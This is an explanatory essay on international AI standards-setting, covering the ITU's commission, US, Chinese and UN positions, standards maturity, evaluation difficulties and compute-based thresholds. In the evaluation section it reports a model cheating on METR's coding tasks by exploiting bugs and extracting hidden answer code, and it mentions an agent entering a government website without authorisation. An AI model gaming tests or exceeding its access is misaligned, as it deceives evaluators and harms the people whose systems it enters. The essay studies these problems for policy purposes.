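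Every government has a vote at the ITU, but those with the expertise to draft a standard have more influence than those that can only vote on the finished text. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-backed institute leads the effort to build a testing system based on the ITU's standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models that underlie many AI products. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) adds that many countries rely on AI they neither develop nor fully control, which limits their ability to shape standards. A country without a frontier developer may have no one who has tested a foundation model with a developer's internal access.

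### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026, according to KT Press' *Kagame Co-Chairs Global Commission Pushing for AI Benefits to Reach Everyone* (2026), and the commission first met in Geneva the following week. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce. The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is vice-chair.

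ITU's *About Us* describes the commission's work as bringing leaders together, examining questions about AI and issuing calls to action. The commission does not write standards, which the ITU's study groups do separately.

ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists 44 founding members. Of these, 27 come from companies or investment funds, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese firm ZTE. Eight are presidents or ministers, from Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. Five head international organisations, and one is a commissioner of the African Union. The last three represent a trade body for mobile operators and two non-profits, one of them a group of business leaders. Nobody represents a university, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has a seat.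 Half of the national governments are African, which is better representation than Africa usually gets.

On 9 July more than 45 organisations and experts protested in the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (ECNL, 2026). The signatories included the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the Ada Lovelace Institute and many groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America. They asked the ITU to admit independent members from civil society and academia, to set up a regular way for civil society to contribute, and to explain how the commission relates to the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance.

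The letter is largely a complaint about integrity in Buchanan and Keohane's sense. For two decades the ITU has promoted the principle that governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society should govern the internet together, and it calls this commission "multistakeholder". Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, also argued from results, telling Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people hear soonest from those AI harms. If she is right, a body without such groups will learn of failures late, even if its members mean well.

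The commission cannot bind anyone, so who sits on it matters less than who sits on a committee whose text will support a law. The ITU says new commissioners will join, but KT Press's report on an online meeting in October did not mention any.

### What would a fairer procedure cost?

Wider participation can slow a committee, and JTC 21 blamed its delays partly on the number of inexperienced experts. But disputes among experienced participants can take just as long. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

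Funding would pay for travel and salaries, and could also cover training before the drafting starts, so that newcomers do not have to learn the rules during meetings. It would help developing countries more if it lasted several years, because a delegate who attends only one meeting has little influence on the text.

Publishing drafts would take little time, yet ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all standards projects under way are confidential. The drafters of the EU's code of practice published drafts and still worked much faster than JTC 21. But openness did not give everyone equal influence. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that model developers had their own workshops with the people leading the drafting.

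Committees could also publish the names and employers of their members. CEN and CENELEC currently forbid participants to reveal who else attends. The one real advantage of confidentiality is that experts can depart from their employers' positions without the employers finding out, and a committee could keep that advantage by publishing the list of members but not who said what. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, shows that the inquiry was still under way in May 2026.

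Giving reasons takes more work. If a draft attracts 1,000 comments and each reply takes half an hour, the replies take 500 hours, or about three weeks for four people working full time, though grouping similar comments would shorten this. The delay seems worthwhile, because a committee that has to explain why it set a limit at 5 per cent and not 2 will find it harder to present a value judgment as a measurement.

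Appeals could cause the longest delays, especially if a standard cannot take effect until the appeal is over. A company that wanted to avoid the standard could then appeal just to gain time. It would be better to let the standard apply during the appeal and to limit appeals to procedural failures, such as a committee ignoring an objection or a member hiding a conflict of interest. ISO and IEC let their national members appeal, but those members do not include job applicants or patients' groups.

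Setting a review date can speed up the first agreement, since members will accept an imperfect text more readily if they know when they can reopen it. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years of publication, which is slow for AI. A standard published in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, might not be reviewed until late 2027. An annual review would suit frontier models better, but the rules would have to specify what happens if members cannot agree on a new version. If the standard lapsed without an agreement, its opponents could end it by prolonging the talks, so the old text should stay in force until members replace it.

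## What have governments accepted and refused on AI standards?

The United States helped write many early international texts on AI. President Trump's first administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2019. The Biden administration and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI in 2023. In 2024 the Biden administration led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and supported a Council of Europe treaty, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* recounts.

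None of these texts contained a technical standard. Governments came closest in Seoul in May 2024, when the EU and 27 countries, including the United States and Britain, agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds.

### What the United States refuses

The Trump administration declined to sign the Paris declaration, although it was not binding and China signed it. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that criticised international efforts for "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. The plan also complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

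The United States has repeatedly opposed international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In September he told the UN Security Council that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

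American officials have been more open to coordinating on particular harms. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. He said the administration had not yet decided how to do this. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Kratsios told the Security Council that bodies like it should share best practices and help countries build their own capacity.

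American officials hold in principle that each country should regulate for itself. Kratsios told the Council that Americans' own representatives would regulate on their behalf, then said, "You should do the same for your people." But American officials have not applied this principle very consistently. They have warned the EU against adding to its AI rules, and Helberg said in Brussels in April that the existing rules were pushing American companies out.

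The US administration also accepts common standards when they are American. CSIS notes that a July 2025 executive order on AI exports promotes worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. At least part of the administration's objection is therefore to other governments, especially China's, having a say in what the standards contain.

The rest has to do with the American lead. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was describing the outside option discussed earlier. His answer might change if the United States lost its lead, or if an accident were serious enough to make going alone look dangerous.

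*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order of 2 June that creates a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. The designation is a kind of capability threshold, but other governments cannot adopt the criteria because they are not allowed to read them.

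### What China offers

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published three days after the American plan in July 2025, treats the UN as the main place for making rules and links those rules to closing the gap between rich and poor countries. That September, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for norms and standards based on international consensus. Xi asked for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

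Chinese diplomats combine this with complaints about American policy. At the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a "clique" that made other countries take sides, and said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he also urged countries to promote open-source models, which is how many Chinese developers release theirs. CSIS interprets China's support for the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence while the United States withdraws. China may have this motive as well as the ones its diplomats state. Making rules by consensus would also give China a veto.

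It is much less clear how much outside checking China would allow. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, which is a much weaker position than agreeing to let inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. As long as the United States refuses any such scheme, China can support international governance without deciding what it would accept on its own territory.

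China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. It could help members buy, adapt and use AI systems, and could well spread Chinese specifications in the process. But the officials describe no power to set binding standards or to check whether members follow them.

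The organisation has about as many founding countries as the Basel Committee has jurisdictions, but much less control over its industry. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Even if every country except the United States joined, the members would have only about a quarter of that computing power.

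### The wording of the Call

The September Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, in the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three requests, each to a different group. Under one, companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Under another, governments and regional organisations should "further develop and coordinate common standards", share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.

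In their third request, the leaders ask UN members to start from the international arrangements that already exist and to "explore creating an international institution". This institution would write standards, "enable verification", and call governments together when a model reaches a capability threshold.

In the Call's cautious wording, UN members would only "explore" the institution, which would "enable" verification but not necessarily carry it out. Governments would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but the Call sets out no further obligation for them. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check that no material has gone missing, so his comparison implies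 a much stronger body than the one described in the text he signed.

The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed, according to Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and other leaders can still sign. Hindustan Times noted at the launch that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Russia were also missing.

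Several signatories also cooperate closely with Washington on AI. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, three months before the Call. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement from the group's June summit in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

### Britain, France and Russia

Britain hopes to reach an agreement through the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which it will chair in 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make AI central to its presidency and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". His speech, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists rigorous testing of frontier models, a system of assurance around their development, and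 enough transparency for governments to see what companies are doing.

The G20's advantage is that the United States and China are both members. It has no treaty and no technical staff, but it can endorse standards that specialists write elsewhere, as its leaders did with Basel III in 2010. But it decides by consensus, so Britain would need the United States to agree to what Kratsios rejected at the same Security Council meeting. Miliband said Britain's AI Security Institute works "hand in glove" with the United States. That relationship may help with test methods, although it did not protect British users from the June suspension of Anthropic's models.

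France prefers to set AI rules through the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France called the Security Council meeting and argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's remit. The Council can make binding decisions, although the United States or China could veto them. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged countries to write common rules within the UN and strengthen safeguards. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron also wants countries to be able to audit models themselves instead of depending on a few private companies.

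Russia agrees with the United States on the role of national governments. Its deputy ambassador told the UN Security Council that states should decide at the national level how humans keep control of AI, and that any dialogue must be inclusive, based on consensus and strictly between governments (尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Restricting dialogue to governments would leave little room for the companies and independent experts that any technical body would depend on.

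### What the UN has set up

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus: a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it. The United States did not block the resolution, but in February 2026 it requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

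Neither the panel nor the Dialogue writes standards. The panel's members serve until February 2029. Its co-chairs have chosen not to recommend policies, because they think doing so would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 UN member states, as well as companies, academics and civil society. It does not cover military uses of AI. Despite its objections, the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The second session is due in New York in May 2027. Some participants in a Brookings discussion pointed out that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

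More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the Geneva session. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments may therefore be less interested in a proposal that offers only safety standards than in one that also pays for laboratories and training.

A November vote on the panel and the Dialogue was much closer. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia had introduced a draft resolution supporting their work. The Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every UN member, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so 43 per cent of the governments that took part supported it.

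The opponents gave different reasons, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN process before its substantive talks began. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

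Norway voted against the draft two months after its prime minister had launched the Call. Russia, which thinks states should set their own controls, had written the draft. The result is a poor guide to how many governments want international AI standards, because much of the vote depended on procedure and on who had drafted the text. The General Assembly plenary was due to consider the committee's resolutions on 15 December. The same governments vote in both, so the plenary usually confirms what the committee has approved.

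At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree by 2027 on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by credible independent oversight (The Brussels Times). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

### Agreement among the technical bodies

In the same month as the divided vote in New York, the ITU met in Doha for its plenipotentiary conference, which sets the organisation's work for the next four years. The 179 member states taking part reached consensus on supporting the development of international AI standards, according to a summary published by IT-Online. They also agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI and to help developing countries build AI skills.

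The ITU reached this agreement on standards even though its members had split 89 to 55 over the Dubai treaty in 2012. But the summary links the standards to "more efficient, resilient" information and communication technologies. An ITU committee could use such a mandate to specify how AI systems manage a phone network or exchange data. It would be much harder for the committee to use it to decide when a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

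Meanwhile, China is working on AI testing through the ITU. At the organisation's AI summit in July, a state-backed Chinese academy asked institutions worldwide to join a new initiative to pool their methods and resources for evaluating foundation models. If governments adopt the resulting benchmarks, they would have a common test, with the academy having some influence over what it measures.

The United States has done similar work in a smaller group. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Members run joint tests and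 compare results, but they do not vote on standards, and no member has to use another's method. The Trump administration has been willing to cooperate in this way, presumably because it leaves every decision about a model with a national government.

The G7 countries have a voluntary framework under which AI developers report on how they manage risk. They updated it in May 2026, but their leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted at Évian in June. The leaders did discuss sharing information about AI incidents.

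### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed directly on one function, communication about AI-related incidents. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi decided to set up a channel for it and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump said the arrangement would not slow American development: the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

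A channel is of little use until both governments know when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The American order issued in June does not meet the first condition, because it is voluntary and deals with access to models before release.

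The threshold could vary a great deal. Triolo thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and read non-public files. If the site had been Chinese, Washington would have had to notify Beijing under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's unless the intrusion had also done serious damage.

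Choosing between these triggers is close to ordinary standards work, and a neutral technical body could help define them. Honest reporting is harder to secure, partly because a report might reveal what a country's models can do. Triolo expected the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

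Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry recorded that Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers much more than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding restricts how armed forces use AI but does not stop companies from developing more capable models. Bessent did not mention any way to verify compliance, which would be difficult because an outsider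 could hardly tell from the results of an operation whether a person or a program had ordered it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Even the vocabulary caused some difficulty. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. In technical writing, "superintelligence" normally means a system far more capable than any human. If diplomats used the term for everything from chatbots to targeting systems, a standards committee would have to redefine it before writing a rule.

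### Positions by function

Governments can accept a function in one setting and refuse it in another, so the table gives the setting when it matters. Accepting a function does not mean agreeing that a world body should carry it out. "The Call's signatories" refers to the original 22 leaders. The last column lists only governments whose silence would affect an agreement.

| Function | Accept | Refuse | Have not said |
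|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The 179 governments in Doha, as part of their support for AI standards in general | No government discussed here | Whether China will use "super intelligence" in technical texts |
| Test methods | The Call's signatories; Britain; China, through the ITU; the United States, among national institutes | The United States, if a global regulator imposes them | Russia |
| Incident notice | The United States and China, with each other; the Call's signatories | No government discussed here | The United States and China, on what counts as an incident |
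| Capability thresholds | The Call's signatories, as a reason to meet; Britain, in the Seoul statement of 2024 | The United States, as part of any global scheme | China |
| Inspection | The Call's signatories, who would explore ways to "enable verification"; France, which wants stronger safeguards | The United States; Russia, which wants states to set their own controls | China, on access to its own laboratories |
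| Limits on development | No government discussed here | The United States | China; Britain; the Call's signatories |

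## Is frontier AI stable and measurable enough to standardise?

Even if governments agreed to let a committee write AI standards, it could only standardise what its experts can describe or measure. As of late 2026, experts can define AI terms and describe management routines fairly well, but they agree on little about how to test the most capable models and on almost nothing about which test results should count as dangerous.

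### From vocabulary to thresholds

Standards for AI vocabulary are the most mature. ISO and IEC published a vocabulary in 2022 and a standard in 2025 that classifies the information developers can disclose about an AI system. Standards for report formats are less developed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet, shows that the ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, including one on what an AI incident report should contain and another on the logs an AI system should keep. This means the United States and China agreed to tell each other about AI incidents before any international reporting form existed.

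Management standards are also well established. ISO/IEC 42001 is designed for organisations of any size that provide or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2023), and in 2025 ISO/IEC added requirements for the firms that audit and certify against it. ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard in 2026 (CEN, *Information technology*, 2026), though only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A separate European security standard sets out 13 principles for protecting AI systems from design to retirement (Help Net Security, *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, 2026). For the most capable models, the EU's code of practice requires developers to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission).

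Management rules like these go out of date slowly because they don't depend on what a particular model can do. For the same reason, they provide little information about how dangerous the model is.

Standards for testing are at an earlier stage. ISO and IEC have published an overview, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), which adapts existing software-testing standards to AI. Another part, on verification and validation, reached its final draft in 2026. Part 7 will cover red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Work on it began in April 2025, and DIN, the German standards institute, still listed it at an early stage in August 2026.

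The draft closest to the needs of frontier AI came from Singapore. It covers benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI, and Singapore presented it in April 2026 to delegates from more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). ISO/IEC list it as a newly registered project. It is due to become a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under development.

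None of the major standards and drafts in the Luxembourg data sheet defines a capability threshold. Developers set their own, such as the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that standards bodies had focused on terminology and were starting on management, while measurement and product testing needed more work. Two years later this is still broadly true, although testing standards are now being drafted.

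### One model, three results

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. From the successes and failures, METR estimates a model's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate comes from fitting a curve of this form:

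probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

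| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ so much because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve falls to one half. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of these tasks. If the model passes nearly all of the longest tasks, the curve has to extend far beyond the longest one set. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors.

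If a treaty imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would escape them under METR's usual rule but face them under either alternative. A standard would therefore have to define cheating, specify who checks for it and how, and fix the scoring. It would also have to fix the number of long tasks and the wording of the instructions, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats, and specify whether the best estimate or the upper end of the interval is compared with the threshold.

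The right scoring rule depends on what the result is for. A company that wants dependable software has good reason to treat cheating as failure. A government worried about hacking would want to know that the model could break into the test, even though this does not prove it could do a week's work without cheating. A standard could require testers to report separately whether the model did the work as intended and whether it broke into the test.

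It would also need rules on publication. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### One model, two scores

The software around a model can affect its test result as much as the scoring method does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software that passes information between a model and a test). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

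The lower score comes from the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. It let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use OpenAI's memory features, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap, because at the highest setting Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. The adapter run also cost about a third less.

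Models are harder to compare when people leave out these details. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure came from the Standard harness, so the proper comparison was with Sol's 62.7 per cent. OpenAI had already complained about Sol's low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in the more generous set-up, but it was also fair to ask what its models can do with the features built for them.

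A standard would have to specify the harness and its version, what the model may remember, which tools it may use, its reasoning setting and how much the tester may spend. A common harness makes sense for comparing companies, but testers should use the strongest set-up a capable user could build when checking a safety threshold, because a model that can attack a power grid only with the help of extra software is still dangerous. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of result, and a standard could require the same.

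### Thresholds based on computation

The EU partly avoids these problems by counting the work that goes into training a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. For most language models, a common approximation is:

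training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold.

This kind of threshold is easy to administer because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, while a test needs a finished model. An inspector can also check the figure against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The inspector would have reason to question a developer that ran those chips for three months and claimed to have stayed well below the threshold.

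But training computation is only a rough guide to capability. Astra's training was the same in every ARC Prize run, yet its scores ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent depending on the harness and the reasoning setting. A training threshold does not account for what users gain by giving a finished model more time or better software.

Training methods also improve. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using an eighth as many, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier.

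The AI Act partly allows for this. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The threshold therefore works best for deciding which models need closer examination.

### How far can a model get while a committee drafts?

Suppose a standard takes 36 months to write and the task horizon doubles every four months, which is close to estimates that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute published in 2026. The horizon would double nine times before the standard appeared, a 512-fold increase. A horizon of 11.3 hours would grow to about 5,800 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

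This extrapolates a trend and is not a forecast. Progress could slow, and METR's current tasks could not measure a horizon nearly that long. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold over the same three years.

The 36 months are realistic, however. ISO committees can choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months, counted from a project's approval. ISO/IEC 42001 took nearly 40 months, from August 2020 to December 2023. EN 18286 took about 38 months from the Commission's request to its adoption in July 2026. Most of that time went into the draft, which reached national bodies for enquiry only on 30 October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*.

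Faster drafting would help only up to a point. On ISO's 36-month track, the committee has about 23 months to prepare its draft, and translation, voting, comments and publication take the other 13. The 24-month track shortens only the drafting. Even if a committee finished its draft on the first day, it would still need those 13 months, and a horizon that doubles every four months would grow more than ninefold in that time.

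A management standard can remain useful despite this kind of growth, since a company needs someone responsible for risk whether its model can work alone for an hour or a month. A standard that names a particular test can become outdated much more easily. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between one model and the next. With the adapter, the score is almost at the maximum.

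### Fixed procedures and changing numbers

Committees can reduce the problem by keeping fast-changing details out of the main text, much as the aviation and shipping organisations update technical annexes without renegotiating their treaties. The main text of an AI testing standard could specify how to choose tasks, handle cheating, report uncertainty and retire a test that has become too easy. An annex could hold the current software versions and threshold values. The EU has a similar arrangement for its computing threshold, which the Commission can change without new legislation. A committee can also publish an imperfect version and start on the next one immediately, as CEN-CENELEC decided to do with the most delayed AI drafts.

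A standard cannot list its test questions in a public annex, because developers could train their models on them. For this reason, ARC Prize does not publish the questions it uses for its main scores. An international standard would need an institution to keep the questions secret, replace them when they leak or become too easy, and show that the new set is about as hard as the old one. A standards committee that meets twice a year is poorly suited to that work.

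Revising the figures in an annex also does not help when the test procedure itself stops working. METR's usual scoring rule gave usable results when models cheated less often, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, METR needed a better way to separate ability from cheating.

Some thresholds are also politically sensitive. Raising one from 40 to 80 hours could exempt a company from costly duties, and deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement. Governments could reasonably let experts replace test questions independently but keep a vote on the thresholds.

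### Joint tests by national institutes

The international network of national AI institutes has begun to learn which details a common test must specify. In its first joint exercise, presented in San Francisco in November 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. They found that small differences in method, and in how each team had optimised the model, could change the results.

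In 2025, Singapore led eight other members of the network in a larger exercise on languages. They tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI grader sometimes disagreed with the human graders. A model that passes a safety test in English may therefore fail it in another language, and two laboratories may grade the same answer differently if only one of them uses human graders.

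A third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. Because agent testing was so new, the participants focused on methodological problems rather than comparing models.

These exercises are good preparation for a standard, and they do not require governments to agree about regulation. They were also politically easy, since the network does not include China and no model's release depended on the results. The 2024 paper on the institutes suggested leaving safety thresholds to like-minded countries and starting cooperation with China on less sensitive subjects, such as incident response plans.

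### What data centres and chips can reveal

A government that does not trust a rival's test reports can still learn something from the rival's hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would draw roughly 10 to 15 megawatts, including cooling. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so an inspector could start by tracing deliveries from a few factories.

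The board thinks inspectors can verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, how the developer divides it between training and serving users, and whether the developer followed its declared safety procedures. Inspectors could combine visits with records that are hard to falsify. They could also fit data centres with tamper-detecting power meters and devices that measure how much data passes between chips. Training keeps many chips busy and constantly exchanging data, so its power use and data traffic should look different from those of answering users' questions.

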